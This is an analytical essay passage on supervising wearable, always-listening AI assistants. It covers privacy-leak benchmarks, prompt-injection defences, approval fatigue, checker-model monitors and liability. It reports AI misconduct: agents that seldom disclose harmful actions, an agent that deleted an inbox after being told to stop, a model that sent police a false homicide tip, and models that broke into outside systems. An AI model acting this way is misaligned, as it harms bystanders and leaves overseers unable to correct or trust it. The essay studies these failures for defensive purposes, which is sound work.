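Sometimes the wearer's interests and the bystander's are directly opposed. For example, a colleague might confide that he is applying for a job the wearer also wants, and she might then ask her assistant to improve her own application. If the assistant uses what he said without telling her, it takes away her choice of whether to take advantage of his trust. One could argue that the assistant may use the remark because nobody would expect her to forget it, but she might have decided not to use it herself. A sensible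 rule would let the wearer break a confidence and be responsible for doing so, but never let the assistant break one on its own initiative.

### Tests of whether models can be discreet

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models keep information within its proper setting. In one task, much like a notetaker's, a model summarised a meeting where some of the people had discussed a secret. GPT-4 revealed private information 39 per cent of the time in situations where people would not have, and ChatGPT did so 57 per cent of the time.

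Models can identify a disclosure as wrong and still make it. *PrivacyLens* (2024), by Shao, Li and colleagues, compared models' answers to questions about privacy with their behaviour when carrying out a task. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26 per cent of cases, even when instructed to protect privacy.

*CIMemories* (2025), by Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, tests conditions closer to those of an assistant with a long memory. It gives models invented user profiles, each with more than 100 personal details that are appropriate to mention in some tasks but not in others. Some models shared details inappropriately at rates of up to 69 per cent. For GPT-5, the rate rose from 0.1 per cent after one task to 9.6 per cent over 40 tasks, and to 25.1 per cent when the researchers ran the same prompts five times. A model that rarely makes this mistake in a single task can therefore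 still reveal a lot over months of use. Telling models to be careful tended to make them share everything or nothing.

OpenAI has released much stronger models since GPT-5, and they may do better. The profiles in *CIMemories* describe the users themselves, so its results don't show how models treat a guest's secrets. The tests also used text, so they left out the mistakes about who spoke that a microphone would add.

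### Overheard speech as information

An assistant can mistake speech or text from other sources for its wearer's instructions, even when nobody means to mislead it. The basic defence is to treat whatever the microphone picks up as information, unless the wearer has deliberately addressed the assistant. If a friend says "Let's meet Thursday", the assistant can treat that as the friend's suggestion and prepare a calendar entry, but only the wearer can authorise sending an invite.

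Engineers can build this separation into the software around the model, so it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that plans its steps from the user's request alone. Anything it reads afterwards can fill in details, such as a date, but can't add a step. The agent completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected agent.

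That is a small drawback, but the design needs a request to start from, and an unprompted assistant doesn't have one. The nearest substitute would be rules that the wearer sets in advance, such as "suggest calendar entries when someone proposes a meeting". The friend's remark could then trigger only a suggestion.

Actions with serious consequences, such as sending a message, spending money or moving an appointment, also need confirmation through a separate channel that overheard speech can't reach. Live Rewind's double-press is a simple example. Before sending a message, the phone could show the recipient and content and wait for a tap. A spoken "yes" from an enrolled voice is weaker protection, as the Portland case suggests. People who use voice control because they can't easily press buttons would need an alternative, such as an adapted switch.

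An assistant should take the opposite approach to requests to stop listening. If a guest says "Please turn that off" and the assistant treats her words as mere information, it may go on to summarise them. Obeying her would lose some of the wearer's notes, but that loss is usually small, so by Horvitz's reasoning the assistant should obey even if it isn't sure who spoke. It would occasionally stop because of a line on television. A hard-of-hearing wearer who relies on Live Rewind would lose more than most, and would need a quick way to turn it back on.

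## Whether the wearer can supervise the assistant

Requiring a tap on a phone to approve a message prevents overheard speech from approving it, but this protects the wearer only if she reads what she is approving. In recent experiments with software agents, people often approved actions they should have refused, even though they were sitting at a screen and expected the agent to ask for approval. Someone wearing a pendant while she cooks or talks to a friend is less likely to notice a mistake.

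### Five conditions

To supervise an assistant, the wearer has to know that it acted, understand why, have time to react, be able to judge whether the action was right, and be able to stop or undo it. All five are difficult for the woman whose speaker moved her dental appointment without being asked.

The speaker can announce the change, but the wearer may be out. It can send a notice to her phone, but then she still needs a screen to supervise it. Either way, she depends on the assistant to report its own mistakes. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks where the harm became apparent only partway through. Agents that went ahead with the harmful action told the user less than 5 per cent of the time.

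She will then have difficulty finding out why it happened. The cue might have been half a sentence she said on the phone two days earlier. If the device has deleted the transcript, as Apple's design does, she can't look it up. She can ask the assistant to explain, but a language model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its decision.

She may also have very little time before the old slot goes, and a friend could read a mistaken message within seconds.

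The wearer can easily judge the dental appointment because she knows her own week. Other actions are harder to judge because they look harmless on their own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to send a report to an approved auditor. The user had allowed it to send only totals, but an earlier step had copied raw invoice data into the file. Similarly, an assistant could ask to send a lunch invitation whose title repeats something a guest said in confidence.

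Finally, the wearer can supervise the assistant only if it obeys her. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

Supervision fails if any one of the five conditions fails. If each condition holds 90 per cent of the time, given that the earlier ones held, the wearer would catch and correct a mistake about 59 per cent of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup>).

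### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets out a similar idea in law. Makers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
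- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Time is missing from the list, although oversight could hardly be effective without it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems, so it doesn't apply to most consumer assistants. The act's high-risk categories include hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, but not making appointments or texting friends. An assistant could become high-risk if it inferred people's emotions from their voices, or if an employer used it to evaluate staff. Inferring mood from a transcript wouldn't count, because the act's definition of emotion recognition requires biometric data. The act also exempts people who use AI for personal purposes from the duties it gives professional users, so the maker would have to provide for oversight. Article 14 is therefore a useful standard of comparison,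 but nearly all wearers get no protection from it.

### Why people stop checking

In her 1983 essay *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask people to monitor the automation. The operators lose their skills through lack of practice but still have to take over when something goes wrong. Similarly, a wearer whose assistant has managed her calendar for a year may no longer know her schedule well enough to spot a wrong entry.

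Bainbridge also drew on research into vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed about 16 per cent of these in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour.

People also rely on a machine instead of checking for themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 1999 with students who monitored gauges during a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, these students responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had no aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, about 65 per cent followed the recommendation, although the gauges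 contradicted it. A wearer who gets no notification from her assistant may likewise assume that nothing has happened.

Article 14 calls for awareness of automation bias, but awareness may not help much. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that the bias affects experts as well as beginners and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

People become habituated to approval requests, as they do to recording lights, and start agreeing without reading. The largest recent test involved Claude Code, an agent for writing and running software from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. One approval request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, which only 13.6 per cent of testers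 refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had little at stake, because they weren't working on their own projects. Even so, the refusal rate was only 13.6 per cent, so more careful users could refuse several times as many dangerous commands and still let many through.

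### How people supervise agents at work

Outside the experiment, Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of requests. Most commands are safe, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents before starting a task, which suggests that people examine a proposal more closely when it covers the whole job. A wearer might also supervise an assistant better by reviewing one plan for the evening than by answering ten separate questions.

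A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a request to run "setup.py" doesn't show what the script contains.

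Experience seems to change how people supervise an AI agent. Blockchain News reports that, in an Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them as stepping in when something looks unusual. That is a sensible way to supervise, but it requires watching the agent work, which the wearer of a pendant cannot do.

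*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners set limits on an agent beforehand, follow its work as it happens or review the result, depending on risk, trust and time pressure. The study also warns designers not to treat repeated approval as a preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. An assistant that learns from a tired wearer's approvals could misread them as a wish for fewer questions about everything.

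### Permission requests during a conversation

Malkin, Wagner and Egelman (2022), in *Runtime Permissions for Privacy in Proactive Intelligent Assistants*, came closest to testing whether people can supervise an ambient assistant. They recruited 23 pairs of people who knew each other, about half of them couples, and asked each pair to talk on a video call about cooking dinner, arranging a weekend and planning a holiday. A researcher typed searches, which took 5 to 25 seconds, so that an assistant appeared to listen and display recipes, weather or flights.

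Before an app could use something the pair had said, a bell rang and a question appeared on the screen, such as whether the weather app could have the word "Hawaii". The participants answered aloud. They tried three arrangements:

- For five minutes, the assistant asked every time.
- For ten minutes, they could also choose to always allow or always deny an app a type of information.
- For another ten minutes, the assistant asked once or twice per app and then seemed to have learned their preferences.

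In each session, one app made a request unrelated to its purpose. A bedtime story app might ask for the last thing somebody had said about dinner. Participants refused more than three quarters of these requests and allowed most of the others. Those who allowed one were mostly inattentive or had got used to agreeing, although the sessions lasted only 25 minutes in total. Few participants suspected spying. They generally thought the assistant had misheard, so they often rightly refused a request without understanding what was wrong with it.

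Every participant found it annoying to be asked every time. The "always" options confused nearly half of them, and a slight majority preferred the version that seemed to learn. Malkin and colleagues also described a fourth design, which would approve everything and let people review it later, and most participants liked that best. Yet only a minority had opened the review screen available during the sessions, mainly out of curiosity, so the researchers expected the fourth design to protect privacy poorly.

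Participants worried much more about what the assistant might do than about what it might hear. One imagined a couple discussing whether to cancel dinner, and the assistant cancelling it before they had decided. The researchers recommended that users manually approve any action that does more than display information, and that the assistant listen only during conversations the user has chosen.

The participants were willing to let researchers record them, and the assistant was simulated. Their task was also fairly easy, because each request concerned words they had just spoken. It would be harder if the assistant acted on Wednesday because of a remark made on Monday.

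Malkin's group also examined whether people can recognise a listening service that captures more than it should. In *Can Humans Detect Malicious Always-Listening Assistants?* (2022), 200 participants took "test drives", in which they submitted sample conversations and immediately saw whether the service would have captured them. Each participant faced one of four kinds of attack on one of three services. Individuals detected between 7.5 and 75 per cent of the malicious services, depending on the attack, while groups did very well collectively.

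If 40 people each had an independent 7.5 per cent chance of detecting the attack that is hardest to detect, the probability that at least one would detect it is 1 − 0.925<sup>40</sup>, or about 96 per cent. An app store could therefore use test drives to screen services before release. But a wearer has no such group to help her check what her own assistant does with her inbox.

### What a daily review would achieve

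Suppose an assistant takes 30 actions a day, 2 per cent of them are harmful, and the wearer needs 20 seconds to check each action. Checking them all takes 10 minutes a day. The assistant takes 0.6 harmful actions a day, or 4.2 a week, so if the wearer catches half, about two a week get through. If she did only as well as Anthropic's testers, 3.6 a week would get through.

She could instead review only the irreversible actions. Suppose there are five of these a day and the mistakes are spread evenly. The third row below shows the result if she spends a full minute on each and catches 80 per cent of the mistakes among them.

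| Review | Time per day | Irreversible harmful actions missed per week | Reversible harmful actions missed per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 actions, half the errors caught | 10 minutes | 0.35 | 1.75 |
| Five irreversible actions, half caught | 1 minute 40 seconds | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| Five irreversible actions, 80% caught | 5 minutes | 0.14 | 3.5 |

Selective review gives the same protection against lasting harm in a sixth of the time, or better protection in half the time, but each week she discovers 3.5 reversible mistakes only after they have happened. Somebody also has to decide which actions belong in which group, and that can change with time, since the dental appointment is reversible only until another patient takes the slot.

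### Asking first, or waiting

Whether people catch a bad request depends partly on what information it includes. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about an agent's proposed actions. With an ordinary approval prompt, they approved 55 per cent of the unsafe actions and took a median of 16 seconds per decision. When the prompt also showed the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5 per cent and took 39 seconds.

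A version that stated the combined effect in one place did best, at 24.2 per cent and 33 seconds, though its advantage over the log could be due to chance. Better information helps, but even with the best design people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than a wearer whose assistant is usually right.

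An assistant can also announce an action, wait, and go ahead unless the wearer cancels. This saves her from having to approve each action, but she has to see the notice before the delay ends. If she looks at her phone at random moments, on average every 15 minutes, a ten-minute delay gives her about a 49 per cent chance of seeing it in time, and an hour gives her about 98 per cent. An hour is fine for a calendar invitation but too long for a taxi. During a long dinner or a night's sleep, even an hour may not be enough.

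An undo button works well for changes to the wearer's own calendar, but it can't reverse a message that another person has already read. The assistant can then only send an apology.

### Limits and standing rules

A spending limit works even if nobody is paying attention. With a cap of $20 a day, the assistant can waste at most $140 a week. A list of approved contacts likewise keeps it from writing to strangers. But the cap doesn't prevent foolish purchases within the limit, and the assistant could still pass a guest's news to an approved contact who shouldn't hear it.

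More general rules can cover whole types of action. Yan tested this with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant as it attempted 18 actions during a day of email and travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions. One group was asked to approve every action. A second was asked only about actions that a model flagged as needing approval. The third first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

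| | Approve every action | Model decides when to ask | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests for approval | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group with rules did worst mainly because its members rarely used the rules to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions the assistant asked about. Setting rules may have made them feel that they had already done the checking. Yan found that participants in all three groups reported a high level of control, so a wearer's confidence is a poor measure of how well she is supervising.

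"Never" is more reliable than "ask", but people have to foresee what to forbid.

### Logs and the false police tip

A daily log lets the wearer catch up on what she missed, if she opens it. In *PrivacyAssist* (2026), a study of a tool for Android phones, only 19.2 per cent of participants regularly checked what their apps had permission to do. Professional operators also miss things, even though they keep far better logs than any wearer will.

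On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had told it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a form for witnesses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's claim to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

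The model had instructions not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions didn't mention forms. People who knew the technology well wrote these standing rules and still left a gap that looks obvious in hindsight.

According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the false tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it to the police. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police learned of the tip only when the company told them in October. Their system had marked it as spam, so no detective followed it up. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

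Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists this kind of form submission among four types of unintended action, and describes the cases as having minimal real-world impact. That seems fair, but it was luck that the spam filter caught the tip. Anthropic had the expertise and a complete record from the first day, but had not looked in the right place.

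Searching logs more thoroughly can take a lot of work. After some of its models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed an incident from January, which it found only in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed, in which software scanned about 481 million transcripts and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the software flagged. That search found no other cases as serious. Logs are worth keeping because they make late discoveries like this possible, but the harm can be long past by then.

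### A second model, and a switch

Software doesn't get bored, so a second model can check each action before it happens. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such design, in which a quick filter flags anything suspicious for a slower stage to examine. The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

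The checker wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. It blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the later experiment. If it caught the same share of harmful actions among the wearer's 30 daily actions as it did among the 52 real cases, about 0.7 harmful actions a week would get through. That is a third of the number that get through when she reviews every action herself and catches half of the harmful ones.

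It might not do as well, though, because the checker mainly compares actions with what the user asked for, and an unprompted assistant has no request to compare them with. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Passing doubtful cases to the wearer doesn't solve this. In Yan's experiment, the model sent all seven unrequested actions to people for approval, and they approved them 46 per cent of the time.

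A physical mute switch is much simpler, and it cuts off the microphone even if the software malfunctions. Participants in Malkin and colleagues' study said it was very important to be able to turn off listening. But five of them said they would forget to turn it off, and the study cites earlier work showing that smart speaker owners rarely press mute. The switch also only keeps the assistant from hearing new speech. An assistant that already has the wearer's email, or has already decided to send a message, could carry on with the microphone off, so the wearer needs a separate way to halt its actions.

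### Whether rules and audits are enough

Some people would say the wearer doesn't need to know about every action. People don't watch each direct debit leave their bank account, and managers don't read every email their staff send. They set limits, check the statement and complain if something is wrong. Experienced programmers already supervise agents in roughly this way, and most of Malkin and colleagues' participants said they would prefer this approach. The assistant would also be much less useful if every action required the wearer's attention.

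Others object that a person can't fairly be held responsible for something she didn't know about and couldn't have prevented. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A wearer who approved a message among dozens of similar requests would be in that position, because she gave formal approval without really supervising the assistant.

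The comparison with a bank account works when the wearer would notice a mistake without checking the log and someone can correct it. A wrong grocery order, for example, arrives at the door, and the shop can take it back. The comparison doesn't work when the assistant reveals a friend's secret in a message. The log might read "Sent lunch invitation to Anna", which is accurate but gives the wearer no reason to open the message. Rules and audits aren't enough for actions like this, and the safest course is for the assistant to draft the message and let the wearer send it.

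### Who answers for the harm

The wearer is currently the first person held responsible for most of the assistant's mistakes, because it acts in her name. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows software agents to form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed their actions. An assistant that books a table with a non-refundable deposit may therefore commit the wearer to paying it. The act lets people avoid the effects of some mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's software, but it does not clearly let them avoid the effects of mistakes made by their own software.

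The European Union's new product liability rules will make claims against makers easier. They cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treat software, including AI, as a product. A claimant has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The rules cover injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data, so they could apply to an assistant that deletes family photographs. They don't cover embarrassment or a lost friendship, which are more likely results of a mistaken message.

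There is a good case for holding makers responsible for unprompted actions. The maker sets the threshold for acting, sees error rates across all its customers and can correct a fault in every device at once. The wearer's responsibility comes from connecting the accounts and choosing the settings. If her approval shifted the blame to her, makers would have a reason to ask for it constantly, and people pay less attention to requests when they are constant.

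A reasonable policy would hold the wearer responsible for actions she requested, or approved after a prompt that clearly stated the consequences, and the maker responsible for actions the assistant chose itself. Actions taken under the wearer's standing rules fall in between. A wearer who allows purchases under $20 should expect to pay for a few bad ones, but a general rule about "keeping in touch with friends" doesn't mean she has agreed to every message it might produce. She may separately be liable for recording, even if the assistant never acts.

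### Why the wearer can't supervise for a bystander

Even a wearer who met all five conditions would judge the assistant's actions by what she knows and wants. If the assistant turns a friend's half-joking remark into an invitation to Lisbon, she can check the dates and the price, but not whether the friend meant it or whether the friend's partner will see the invitation and wonder why nobody mentioned the trip. Her interests may also differ from other people's, as when something a colleague told her in confidence would help her own job application.

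A request for approval can itself cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Several pairs in Malkin and colleagues' study worried that the assistant would reveal one person's secret to others in the household, such as plans for a surprise party. A prompt on a kitchen display asking whether to book the party would reveal the plan, even if the wearer immediately tapped "no".

The bystander gets no notice, log or undo button, and usually doesn't know that there was anything to approve. The Philadelphia police were in much the same position for 81 days, until Anthropic searched its records and told them about the tip. A friend of the wearer would have to rely on the wearer to notice the mistake, recognise that it was harmful to someone else, and admit it.
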